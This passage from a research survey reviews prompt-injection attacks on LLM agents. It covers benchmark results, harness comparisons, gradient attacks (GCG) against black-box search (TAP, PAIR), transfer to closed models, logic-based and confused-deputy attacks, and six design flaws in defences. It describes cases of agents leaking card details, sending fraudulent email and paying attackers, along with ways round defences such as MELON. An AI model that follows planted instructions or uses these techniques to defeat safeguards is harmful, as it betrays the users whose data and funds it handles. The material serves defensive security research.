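The attacks came from a game in which 947 people tried to break the applications. Each player faced one of seven models and received a score after every attempt. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, and 10,935 of them (5.6%) reached the passing score of 75 out of 100. The researchers then tried the successful attacks on all seven models and kept 210 with high average scores. To test a new model, they run the 21 attacks chosen for each application at all three levels, five times each, which gives 3,150 outputs.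 The model's vulnerability score is the average over all these outputs.

The 210 attacks selected for their strength had a mean score of 0.56 across models and levels, compared with 0.18 for those the researchers released publicly. But the selection favours attacks that work on many models. The benchmark's later version covers 34 models, at most seven of which were in the game, so players had not adapted the attacks to most of them.

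In this later version, models that could reason before answering were generally more secure with reasoning turned on, except for the smallest ones. Larger models were not clearly safer than smaller ones from the same family. Closed models did better overall than open-weight models, but the comparison is uneven because the closed models ran with any filters their providers had added, while the open-weight models ran with none. An outsider cannot remove a provider's filters to test the model alone, so even a test designed to isolate the model also tests part of the provider's service.

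Bazinska and colleagues reason that a model that is weak against a single-step attack will also be weak against longer ones. This is plausible, but an agent's security also depends on its harness. If the email assistant's harness required the user to confirm every message before sending it, many successful attacks on the model would do no harm. The researchers deliberately exclude external defences like this from the benchmark. They also acknowledge that it cannot be used to estimate how often an agent would encounter a poisoned document.

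### Changing the harness around the same model

A researcher can find out how much the harness matters by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. Puppala, Hossain and colleagues did this in *Agent-Fence*, running Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, in eight agent designs. They converted 91 factual questions into multi-turn research tasks and attacked each agent gradually without resetting it.

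The attacker has black-box access, with no weights or private configuration, and works only through channels that the agent is meant to read, such as web pages, tool results and shared memory. The researchers who judge the result have grey-box access because they can also read the execution trace. They count a "security break" when the trace shows, for example, that the agent used a forbidden tool, obeyed someone without authority, or stored a planted instruction as its own goal. Someone testing a closed product could use the same attacks but would miss any break that never led to a visible action.

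The average break rate ranged from 0.29 for a design based on LangGraph to 0.51 for one based on AutoGPT. Since the model and tasks were the same, the difference must come from the design, apart from random variation. The researchers also switched off individual parts of two agents. Without persistent memory, some kinds of break became up to 35% less frequent. An outsider could not run this experiment on a commercial agent that has no setting to turn off memory.

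Puppala and colleagues say their results do not rank the products that share the tested agents' names. They gave all eight agents similar prompts, tools and budgets wherever possible, so the "AutoGPT" in the experiment differs slightly from the program people download. When they repeated part of the experiment with another model, the break rates changed, but the relative differences between designs remained.

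Chen and colleagues compared harnesses on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks. In 1,998, a third party attacks an innocent user, and in the other 1,878 the user is the attacker. An attacking agent developed each attack in at most 10 rounds. The researchers then ran these attacks unchanged against every combination of model and harness.

With GPT-5.2 as the model, indirect attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in the OpenAI Agents SDK and 35.6% of the time in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Direct attacks succeeded 58.8% and 38.6% of the time, respectively. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks in both harnesses (80.5% and 78.5%), so OpenClaw's lower attack success rates do not come from a general failure to complete tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the harness is the main factor in security for most of the agents they tested.

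The data only partly support this. The attacking agent practised on the OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.1, so the attacks may suit that harness better than OpenClaw. Attacks developed against OpenClaw might narrow the gap or reverse it. The choice of model also had a larger effect than the choice of harness in some cases. Within OpenClaw, indirect attacks succeeded 41.7% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 17.7% with GPT-5.5. This difference of 24 percentage points is about twice the 11-point difference between the two harnesses with GPT-5.2.

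*Agent Hacks Agents* (July 2026) varied both the model and the harness, running MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each in the harnesses of two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. With three collections of test scenarios, this made 18 settings. In each, an AI researcher agent wrote down why it expected the target to fail, then designed and ran an attack and checked the explanation against the execution trace. The agent could keep an explanation for later use if the evidence supported it at least three times and one of those attacks did harm.

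The final test used new cases and allowed one attack on each, with no feedback. Attacks based on the stored explanations succeeded in 47.0% of cases, versus 32.8% for the best rival method. Some of this lead may come from the models that wrote the attacks, since the new method used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 while its rivals used Qwen-3.7-Max. When the new method also used Qwen to write attacks against DeepSeek in Claude Code, it tied with the best rival on one collection, led clearly on another, and was about one point ahead on the third.

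Explanations found in one harness also worked in the other, though less well. Those from Claude Code succeeded in 37.7% of cases on Codex, about 6 percentage points below explanations found on Codex itself. Those from Codex succeeded in 40.8% of cases on Claude Code, about 9 points below explanations found there. The researchers also used the explanations to write repairs, such as a check for authorisation before a privileged action. These lowered the attack success rate on one collection by 41 points, although the attacks were not adapted to the repairs.

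The clearest evidence about harnesses comes from a side experiment. The researchers took attacks that Chen and colleagues had already published and replayed them without changes on 98 cases for each combination. Only the model and the harness differed:

| Model | ASR in Claude Code | ASR in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 53.1% | 16.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.7% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.1% | 36.7% |

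Moving from Claude Code to Codex lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 37 points with MiniMax and raised it by 21 points with Kimi. Neither harness was safer for all three models. This does not fit easily with Puppala and colleagues' finding that the differences between designs stayed the same when they changed the model, although they ran only some of their tests on a second model. Some ASRs may also be low only because the model uses that harness's tools badly. Until more combinations have been tested, it is safer to treat an ASR as a property of one model in one harness than to score the security of either separately.

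*Agent Hacks Agents* refers to "production agents" in its title, but these six combinations are not the products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with their own models. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing such a product when they ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Direct attacks succeeded less often against that agent (26.9%) than against any other they tested, and its 25.2% rate for indirect attacks was among the lowest. Both its model and its harness differed from those of the other agents, so either or both could explain the low rates.

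### Attacking the finished product

A test of the finished product includes the seller's real prompts, filters and model, even though the tester cannot see them. Li and colleagues ran such a test in February 2025 by attacking MultiOn and Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. They wrote that they did not know how either agent worked internally.

In one experiment, researchers built a website for a refrigerator they had invented, with a form that asked for credit card details. They also planted Reddit posts that directed agents to the site. Ordinary shoppers were unlikely to find the posts because the product did not exist. Computer Use gave away the card number and address in all 10 trials when it reached the site through a Reddit post, but the attack failed in all 10 trials when the researchers sent it there directly. They concluded that the agent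 trusted the site because a well-known platform had linked to it. A benchmark that places the attack text directly in the context would miss this effect.

Two other attacks on Computer Use also succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials. In one, the agent downloaded and ran a file from a website the researchers had made look suspicious. In the other, it emailed fraudulent messages from the user's account to one of the user's contacts.

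These perfect scores are easy to misread. The researchers generally started counting once the agent had landed on a planted post. For a real user,

P(harm) = P(agent reaches the post) × P(harm | agent reaches the post),

and the trials measured only the last term. If one shopping request in 1,000 led to such a post, even an attack that always worked from there would harm one request in 1,000. To measure how often agents reach a planted post, the researchers would have had to fill popular pages with malicious content, and they chose not to disturb real communities.

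Ten trials is also a small sample. An attack with a true success rate of 74% would succeed ten times in a row in about one of every 20 experiments (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). All ten trials in the credit card experiment used the same post, so they show that one attack was reliable but give less evidence about how many others would have worked.

The researchers also had to supply part of the system. Computer Use could not start with the user already logged in to an email account, so they put the login details in the system prompt, along with the credit card number. A customer who never gave the agent this information would not have been exposed in the same way.

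The results are now out of date because Anthropic has since replaced the models behind its agents several times. Li and colleagues' first attacks on MultiOn worked, but the company disabled the product before the researchers could measure a success rate, so nobody can repeat the test.

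## Why gradient optimisation does not suit closed agents

Gradient optimisation uses derivatives of a model's loss to choose the tokens of an attack. This requires the model's weights, which most people who test commercial agents don't have, so they cannot use the method directly. That may be less of a handicap than it seems, because black-box search has outperformed gradient optimisation even on an agent whose weights the attacker had.

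### The objective and its gradient

The stranger who wants the email assistant to forward a letter has to choose the tokens of one email. In Hofer and colleagues' notation, this means finding the text x_adv that makes a target output y* as probable as possible. The model produces y* one token at a time, so the probability is a product:

P(y* | x) = P(y*₁ | x) × P(y*₂ | x, y*₁) × P(y*₃ | x, y*₁, y*₂) × …

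Here x is the whole context, including the email. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned this into a loss to minimise:

L(x) = −log P(y* | x).

Suppose the target has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36, and the loss is about 1.02. If a different word in the email raises the first probability to 0.7, the product rises to about 0.50 and the loss falls to about 0.69.

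Zou and colleagues designed Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) for jailbreaks, and it became the standard gradient attack on language models. Their target was a short opening in which the model agrees to the request, because a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to comply.

To find the gradient, an attacker must calculate how a small change to one input token would affect the loss. The model turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer combines these numbers using its own weights and passes the result to the next layer. The effect of the change on the output is therefore a product of its effects at every layer. These effects all depend on the weights, so an attacker who can only send text and read replies cannot calculate them.

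The gradient makes the search manageable. With a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to replace a single token. A single gradient calculation estimates how much each replacement would lower the loss. GCG takes the most promising replacements, picks a random batch of them, and runs the model on each to find its true loss. It keeps the best one and repeats from the new string.

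### Four obstacles

GCG cannot run on closed models because sellers keep the weights on their own servers. This obstacle disappears if the product uses an open-weight model or if the seller is testing its own agent, but tool calls, the unstable search and the cost are still obstacles.

Gradients cannot pass through tool calls. A derivative measures how a small change in input changes the output, but a mail tool either sends an email to a stranger's address or doesn't. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore used only gradient-free attacks to test *PIPETTE*, a method for training agents to resist injections.

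An attacker with the weights can still calculate the gradient for a single model output. Hofer and colleagues did this with a target sentence in which the agent agrees to the attacker's request. In a small comparison, this succeeded in about 13% of cases, against about 5% with the exact tool call as the target. But agreeing to forward a letter is a separate step from forwarding it, so the search optimises a substitute for the attacker's goal.

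The search is also unstable because tokens are discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel by any small amount, but no token lies halfway between "letter" and "invoice". The gradient is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier methods at making Vicuna, an open-weight model, produce an exact string. Two never succeeded and the third succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 88% for GCG.

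Even GCG can get stuck. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes searches that kept running without lowering the loss, and longer strings did not help. When the researchers lengthened a 20-token string meant to work on many inputs, its success rate on new inputs dropped to 64.1% at 25 tokens and 45.5% at 30. They suspect that the longer strings fitted the training examples too closely.

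The attacker also has to send text, which the agent's software may split into different tokens from the ones the search chose. Hofer and colleagues discarded every candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back.

GCG is also expensive. The original settings are 500 steps with 512 candidates each, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the total:

500 × 512 = 256,000 queries.

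The search produces one string, which is 20 tokens long in *Faster-GCG* (2024), a later attempt to reduce the computation the method needs. At one query per second, the search would take about three days. But the stranger in the earlier example had only 20 practice attempts.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compares this budget with that of PAIR, the black-box method it introduces. In PAIR, one language model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and a verdict on whether the jailbreak worked, and tries again. PAIR had a limit of 90 queries per request, and GCG used about 2,800 times as many. PAIR succeeded on 88% of harmful requests to Vicuna, and GCG on 56%.

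GCG's queries run on the attacker's own computers, where no seller can notice or block them, but PAIR has to send its queries to the target. Each PAIR query requires a full reply from the target as well as work by the attacking model. Black-box search becomes more expensive against agents, where it can take hundreds of complete runs for a single task, according to He and colleagues.

### A direct comparison on AgentDojo

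In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues published a comparison of gradient optimisation and black-box search on the same agent. They chose 5 user tasks and 4 injection tasks from each of AgentDojo's four domains and paired them within each domain, which gave 80 task pairs. The targets were Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, two small open-weight models with about 4 billion parameters each, and GPT-5, a closed OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

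GCG represented the gradient methods. It tuned 30 tokens around a plain statement of the attacker's request. Each search ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, a total of 204,800 candidates.

The black-box method was Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an extension of PAIR that uses three models. An attacker model writes several injections, the target agent responds to each, and an evaluator model scores the responses. TAP keeps the highest-scoring injections, and the attacker model writes new variations of them. Hofer and colleagues kept at most eight injections at a time, with three variations of each, and stopped after five rounds, so each search tried at most about 120 injections. They used GPT-5 as the attacker model and GPT-5-mini as the evaluator.

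Each search ran four times from different starting points, and every resulting injection was tested six times, because an agent may act differently on the same input. Each attack had a single-task version, written for one known request, and a task-universal version.

| Attack | Target | ASR, single-task | ASR, task-universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP | Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 45.2% |
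| TAP | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GCG, tuned on open-weight models | GPT-5 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG on Qwen3-4B, although GCG had access to the weights and TAP used only the agent's responses. Lack of access therefore cannot explain GCG's lower success rate. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours for a single-task search where GCG took 1.5, and 2.4 hours for a task-universal search where GCG took 21.9. This comparison excludes the fees for using GPT-5.

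The averages combine domains with very different results. Single-task TAP succeeded in about 67% of attempts in the Slack domain, where simply stating the attacker's request worked in about 25%. In the workspace domain, task-universal GCG did at least as well as TAP.

Task-universal TAP succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts on GPT-5, but at least once in four attempts on 30% of the task pairs. It failed completely on GPT-5 in the travel domain, which the researchers had kept out of the search.

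### Why gradients helped so little

To test whether the gradient helped, Hofer and colleagues ran a second version of GCG that proposed replacement tokens at random and was otherwise identical. On Qwen3-4B, in the Slack and workspace domains, the random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the gradient version in about 25%. The random version still used the loss to choose among its candidates, so it needed the model's token probabilities but not its gradients.

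Hofer and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss landscape, in which every possible string is a location and its loss is the height. On a smooth landscape, walking downhill leads to a low point. The landscape for agent injections seems to be so rough that the local slope is a poor guide to where the low points are, and broad random exploration works just as well as following the slope. Hofer and colleagues cite Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), who reported a similar result for jailbreaks.

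They also argue that an injection's overall structure and meaning matter more than its exact tokens, and that a language model is better at finding a convincing structure than a search that replaces one token at a time. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. Moving the tuned tokens to different positions around the attacker's request, without changing the number of tokens, raised GCG's success rate in the workspace domain from about 3% to about 14%. The next section covers attacks that work through meaning.

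*Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents* (Hofer, 2025), a master's thesis on the same project, reports a similar gap, 45.2% against 25.2%, but attributes it mainly to another cause, the difference between the conditions in which GCG tunes its string and those in which the agent runs. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

The comparison also depends heavily on the attacker model. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate of task-universal TAP on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's 24.1%. The single-task version fell only from 44.6% to 36.6%. The results therefore show that a strong language model, using what it has learned about persuasion and software, wrote better injections than GCG could find with a small model's weights, but not that black-box search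 beats gradients in general.

Some of the study's limitations could have favoured GCG. TAP's evaluator was unreliable on Qwen3-4B, where only 52.3% of the attacks it judged successful actually were, and a better evaluator might have improved the search. Some attacker models also refused to write injections. With GPT-5-mini, about 23% of searches still ended in a refusal or an empty text despite measures to prevent this.

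Other limits could have favoured TAP. The researchers computed gradients only on models with about 4 billion parameters and ran each search on a single GPU. They describe GCG as unstable "under reasonable compute budgets", so it is unclear how it would perform with a much larger budget or on a much larger model. A seller testing its own agent could afford both. The researchers did not test other gradient methods, and they compared GCG with TAP only on Qwen3-4B because they could not run TAP on Gemma3-4B.

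Gradient optimisation works well for some purposes. Zou and colleagues used it to get Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests, counting any reply that looked like an attempt to comply as a success. Chao and colleagues compared the rule-based judge from that work with human judgements and found that it wrongly counted 23% of harmless responses as jailbreaks. But GCG's lower success rate on agents is probably due more to the difficulty of producing a correct tool call than to how success was judged.

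### Transfer from open to closed models

An attacker without the weights of a closed model can tune a string on an open-weight model and hope that it also works on the closed one. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tuned strings on several open-weight models at once and reported success rates of up to 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. They suggested that the GPT models may have been easier to attack because Vicuna, one of the open-weight models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

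Chao and colleagues soon found much weaker transfer to other models. Strings that GCG tuned on Vicuna succeeded on 57% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 4% of those to a newer version of GPT-4 and to Google's Gemini. They never worked on Claude or on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Jailbreaks that PAIR wrote for Vicuna transferred better to GPT-4 (27%) and Gemini (25%). Chao and colleagues attribute this to the jailbreaks' ordinary language, which other models also understand.

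Hofer and colleagues repeated the test for agents. They took GCG strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models, using 20 task pairs:

| Model | Single-task ASR | Task-universal ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
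| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each | Under 2% each |

The source rates are higher than in the main experiment because the researchers selected strings that had already worked. This selection should have helped transfer too, which makes the near-total failure on GPT-5 and Claude more striking.

The developers' choices of architecture and training data probably affect whether the strings transfer more than model size does. The strings still worked in about a quarter of attempts on Qwen3-235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model. An attacker who learns that a commercial product runs on a larger Qwen model would therefore have good reason to optimise strings on a small one, but those strings would be almost useless against a product built on GPT-5.

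These figures apply to strings tuned on a single model. Zou and colleagues tuned theirs on several, which Hofer and colleagues acknowledge might improve transfer between companies' models. Hofer and colleagues also leave open whether the gap will last as open-weight models become more capable. The problem may extend beyond gradient attacks. Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) in which 95 attacks that worked on Qwen failed on every closed model.

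### Published attacks and real attackers

Only 6 of the 37 prompt injection attack papers in a survey by Wang and colleagues used gradient-based optimisation. The survey was published in February 2026 and covers papers up to October 20, 2025. Another 8 papers optimised attacks without gradients, using methods such as evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the most successful texts, or reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write attacks by rewarding success.

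In the other 23 papers, researchers did not optimise their attacks. They wrote templates by hand in 16, hid instructions in unusual formats in 4, and had a language model write the attack without an iterative search in 3. These counts reflect what researchers chose to publish, and some of the papers cover attacks on models that were not agents. The counts don't measure which method succeeds most often or which ones criminals use.

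In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that people who attack machine learning systems in practice rely on simple tactics. They looked for gradient-based attacks in a public database of AI incidents and found none. They then obtained data from a security company with an image-based detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords.

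In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues found that most of these were unlike anything in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a sample of 4,600 uncertain pages, in which the researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to evade detection. The attackers had used basic image edits such as cropping, masking and blurring, and the researchers found no sign of optimisation.

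Simple edits can leave visible traces, which matters because a phishing page also has to fool a person. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people pages that had evaded a commercial detector. Most participants easily recognised some pages as fake, but other pages fooled most of them, including computing experts.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to finish, while the team in third place used 608 and finished first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers conclude that counting queries is a poor way to measure how much effort an attack takes, because it leaves out people's time. The same objection applies to comparing GCG's 256,000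 queries with PAIR's 90.

This evidence cannot prove that real attackers never compute gradients, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, so it would have excluded any page optimised well enough to be confidently classified as genuine. The study also predates commercial LLM agents. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and reports no new search for such attacks.

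Gradients can also be more useful against other kinds of system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adapted GCG to files and found that the gradient was good at identifying which parts of a file to change. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker might try random changes instead. So the poor performance of gradients in Hofer and colleagues' experiment may be specific to agents and text.

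### Substitutes for the gradient

Researchers have shown that attackers can, in principle, approximate the gradient without access to the weights, using token scores, surrogate models or feedback from fine-tuning. Whether this works on a particular product depends largely on what its interface returns.

Token scores are the most direct substitute for gradients. Text does not allow the tiny changes that reveal an image classifier's gradient, but if a service returns the probability of each target token, the attacker can calculate the loss L for any candidate and keep the best one. The random version of GCG worked this way and did at least as well as the gradient version. For someone attacking an agent, access to scores may therefore be almost as useful as access to the weights.

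A surrogate is a model the attacker uses in place of the target, either an open-weight model or a copy trained on the target's answers. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned to evade the real one. The experiments on transfer suggest that this method is much harder to use against an agent when the surrogate comes from a different model family.

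When a customer fine-tunes a copy of a closed model, the service may also report a training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the customer's examples. This loss is closely related to L, and researchers have used it to guide attacks on a closed model. The method requires the provider to offer fine-tuning for that model and report the loss in enough detail.

Sellers can therefore make optimisation harder without changing the model. They can withhold token scores, limit the number of queries, or report training losses less precisely. These restrictions also affect honest customers, who use scores to judge how confident a model is and losses to check whether their training is working. Withholding scores and losses would not have stopped TAP, because it needed only the agent's replies and tool calls. A seller can hide many of the tool calls, but it has to show customers the replies.

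## Logic-based attacks

A logic-based attack manipulates an agent through what a message means for its task, permissions or workflow, rather than through a numerically tuned token string. An attacker who sees only the agent's replies and tool calls can still write such a message. For example, a stranger's email might present forwarding a confidential letter as part of the user's request. If the attack succeeds, the email assistant sends the letter because it treats the stranger's instruction as part of its job.

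A rough test of whether an attack is logic-based is to reword it without changing its meaning. A logic-based attack should keep much of its effect, whereas a tuned string depends on its exact tokens. The meaning includes who seems to be speaking. Ji and colleagues tested GPT-4o with AgentDojo's standard templates, which wrap the same request in different words. A bare to-do note succeeded in 3.7% of attempts, a command to ignore earlier instructions in 5.4%, and a template posing as an urgent message from the user in 47.7%.

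Two older ideas from computer security, the business-logic flaw and the confused deputy, help to explain how such attacks do harm.

### Business-logic flaws

Suppose an online shop hands over goods before it has verified the payment. A dishonest customer can then get free goods using only the functions that the shop offers, in an order that its software accepts. *Business logic vulnerability*, a reference page from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives a similar example and defines these flaws as ways of using an application's legitimate processing flow that harm the organisation.

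Researchers at Indiana University and Microsoft found logic flaws in real online shops that took payment through services such as PayPal. Their study, *How to Shop for Free Online*, traces these flaws to the difficulty of coordinating the order records held by the shop, the payment service and the customer's browser. The researchers were able to buy products at a deep discount or for nothing (Pepitone, 2011, *Shop for free! Researchers cheat PayPal checkout*).

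Automatic tools often miss logic flaws. According to MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, these flaws usually involve legitimate use of an application and produce no clear error in the code. For example, a scanner can't identify shipping goods before payment as a flaw unless someone has given it a rule against doing so.

Tool calls that look harmless one at a time can also add up to a harmful result. *STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) presents an automated pipeline that looks for such chains. In one of its examples, a few file operations that each look like housekeeping destroy the only copy of an important document. Language models plan a chain of two to six tool calls, run it in a simulated environment to check that it works, and write requests that would lead an agent through it. The harm appears only at the last call, and the attacking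 model has up to three turns to get the agent to make that call.

The pipeline produced 483 cases. On average the attacks succeeded in 91.2% of them, and the rate was above 90% for seven of the eight agents tested. In a comparison on 390 cases, *STAC* succeeded in 95.1%, while a rival method that also breaks a harmful task into parts succeeded in 53.2%. The rival neither requires the early steps to look harmless nor tests its chains in the environment, and either difference could explain the gap.

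These rates are for an attacker who is the agent's user and has grey-box access. The attacker knows the tool definitions, the available data and the starting state of the environment, but not the weights or the system prompt. Li, He and colleagues also wrote the earlier turns of each conversation in advance, so the agent started with a history of cooperating. In a separate test, attackers without grey-box access did substantially worse.

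### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who should not have it. The term comes from an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code) with permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user was not allowed to overwrite that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system permitted the write and the billing data were lost.

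The compiler had some authority from the user and some of its own, with no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. To send debugging output to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

The email assistant similarly can send mail with the user's authority and reads text from strangers. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, describes the problem as an authorised agent being used for an unintended purpose.

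Capabilities alone would not protect the letter, because the user has given the assistant permission to send her mail. *Silent Egress* (2026) explains that in the classic cases it is unclear whom the program is serving, whereas with an agent it is unclear what the user intended, because her request and the planted instructions arrive in the same context.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers can fix a classic confused deputy but that language models are "inherently confusable". The post therefore recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software. One rule it discusses would give a model processing someone's text no more privileges than that person has. Under this rule, the assistant could not forward the letter after opening the stranger's email. If applied to every email, the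 rule would also prevent much of the useful work that honest messages ask for.

The confusion can spread when several agents work together. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user lets an agent read her inbox to summarise invoices. A planted message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance agent without mentioning that its own access was read-only. The payment service receives valid credentials but nothing showing that the request began in an email.

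Some researchers define the term more narrowly. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), R is the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R,

for instance when an employee who may not see the salary database gets an agent with access to read it out. Hardy's compiler fits this definition. The email assistant does not, because its user has every right to forward her own letter. A test report that uses the term should therefore state whose permissions the attack exceeded.

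### How an attack is found and why it works

Optimisation is a way of finding an attack and logic is a reason why an attack works, although researchers sometimes contrast the two. An attacker can find an attack by hand, by automated search or with gradients. The attack may work through its meaning, by making a request seem legitimate. It may work through the structure of the workflow, by exploiting which tools the agent may use and in what order. Or it may work through token statistics, the model's learned associations between particular tokens and what follows them, whatever the text would mean to a human reader.

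| Found | Works through meaning | Works through workflow structure | Works through token statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | AgentDojo's template that poses as the user | A shopper's use of a shop that delivers before payment | Few examples, because people cannot easily guess which strings will work |
| By search without gradients | Injections written by TAP | Tool chains from *STAC* | The version of GCG that proposes tokens at random |
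| With gradients | Few examples, because the search changes one token at a time | Few examples, for the same reason | GCG |

Real attacks can belong in several cells. When Hofer and colleagues used GCG against agents, they optimized tokens around a plain statement of the attacker's request, so the attack used both the request's meaning and token statistics.

Optimisation can also produce effective logic-based attacks, so the table gives reason to doubt that logic has replaced optimisation in attacks on agents. Nasr and colleagues produced many of theirs with an evolutionary search in which a language model suggests the changes. On AgentDojo, this search succeeded in over 95% of cases against each of two defences that had held the benchmark's fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%. One of the resulting attacks exploited the agent's workflow by presenting the attacker's task as an administrative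 requirement that the agent had to meet before it could do the user's task.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 644 security tests for agents, also automates the search. One model plans an attack, another writes and revises it in response to what the agent does, and a third judges whether it worked. Some of these attacks use a method called TextGrad when progress stalls. TextGrad needs no derivatives of the target, because its "gradients" are criticisms written by a language model.

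Attackers of closed agents have therefore turned to optimisation methods that don't need gradients. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, too, most of the papers that reported optimised attacks used gradient-free methods.

Ji and colleagues instead distinguish their own "logic-driven" attacks from "syntactic optimization", meaning black-box or gradient search for text that gets past a filter. They place most earlier adaptive attacks, including those of Nasr and colleagues, in the second category and argue that this approach often overlooks flaws in how a defended agent is built. A search guided only by a score may indeed never reveal which part of a defence failed, but the distinction mixes how an attack is found with why it works. The search by Nasr and colleagues found attacks that exploit the workflow, and Ji and colleagues generated most of their own attacks with an automated loop.

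Ji et al. and Nasr et al. both attacked MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. Both attacks used text that has a different effect in each run. Ji et al. wrote theirs by hand with only slight adjustments, and it succeeded in 4.5% of cases. Nasr et al. searched for theirs using full knowledge of MELON, and it succeeded in 95%. Ji et al. tested on GPT-4o and Nasr et al. on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, so the search may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that a logic-based attack can succeed much more often when the attacker also optimises its wording.

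### Six design flaws in defences

To learn why defences fail, Ji and colleagues tested nine of them on three collections of attacks. Two researchers independently read the logs of every failure and then settled their disagreements. This was grey-box work, since an outsider testing a closed product would have no such logs. They identified six root causes:

| Design flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Imprecise control over which tools the agent may use | A defence picked an attacker's tool because it resembled the one the task needed |
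| Imprecise control over tool parameters | A plan allowed a payment but did not fix the recipient |
| Incomplete isolation of malicious information | An error message carried planted text to a model that should have seen only trusted input |
| Judgement errors by models that check the agent | A checking model accepted the opening of an account as a possible step towards comparing investments |
| Inadequate coverage of security policies | An automatically written rule allowed a payment tool without limiting who could receive the money |
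| Poor generalisation by fine-tuned models | A model trained mainly to resist instructions in documents did badly when they arrived in tool results |

The flaw in parameter control appeared in IsolateGPT, a defence in which one model plans the task before the agent reads any outside text. A user asked the agent to refund a payment from a friend, and the model sensibly planned to read the recent transactions and then send the money. One transaction contained planted instructions to pay a different account, and the agent followed them. IsolateGPT allowed the payment because sending money was already in the plan. As in a business-logic flaw, the agent used permitted tools in a permitted order. It was also a confused deputy in the broad sense, since it followed a stranger's instructions to send the user's money.

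Ji and colleagues attribute the first four flaws in the table to architecture and the last two mainly to gaps in configuration or training data, which a developer could narrow without redesigning the defence. Their results may also understate how well some defences work. CaMeL, which has a trusted model write a program for the task before any outside data arrives, is meant to work with security rules that people write. The researchers switched off every component that needed manual configuration, so they did not test CaMeL as a careful operator would run it.

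### Attacks adapted to the user's task

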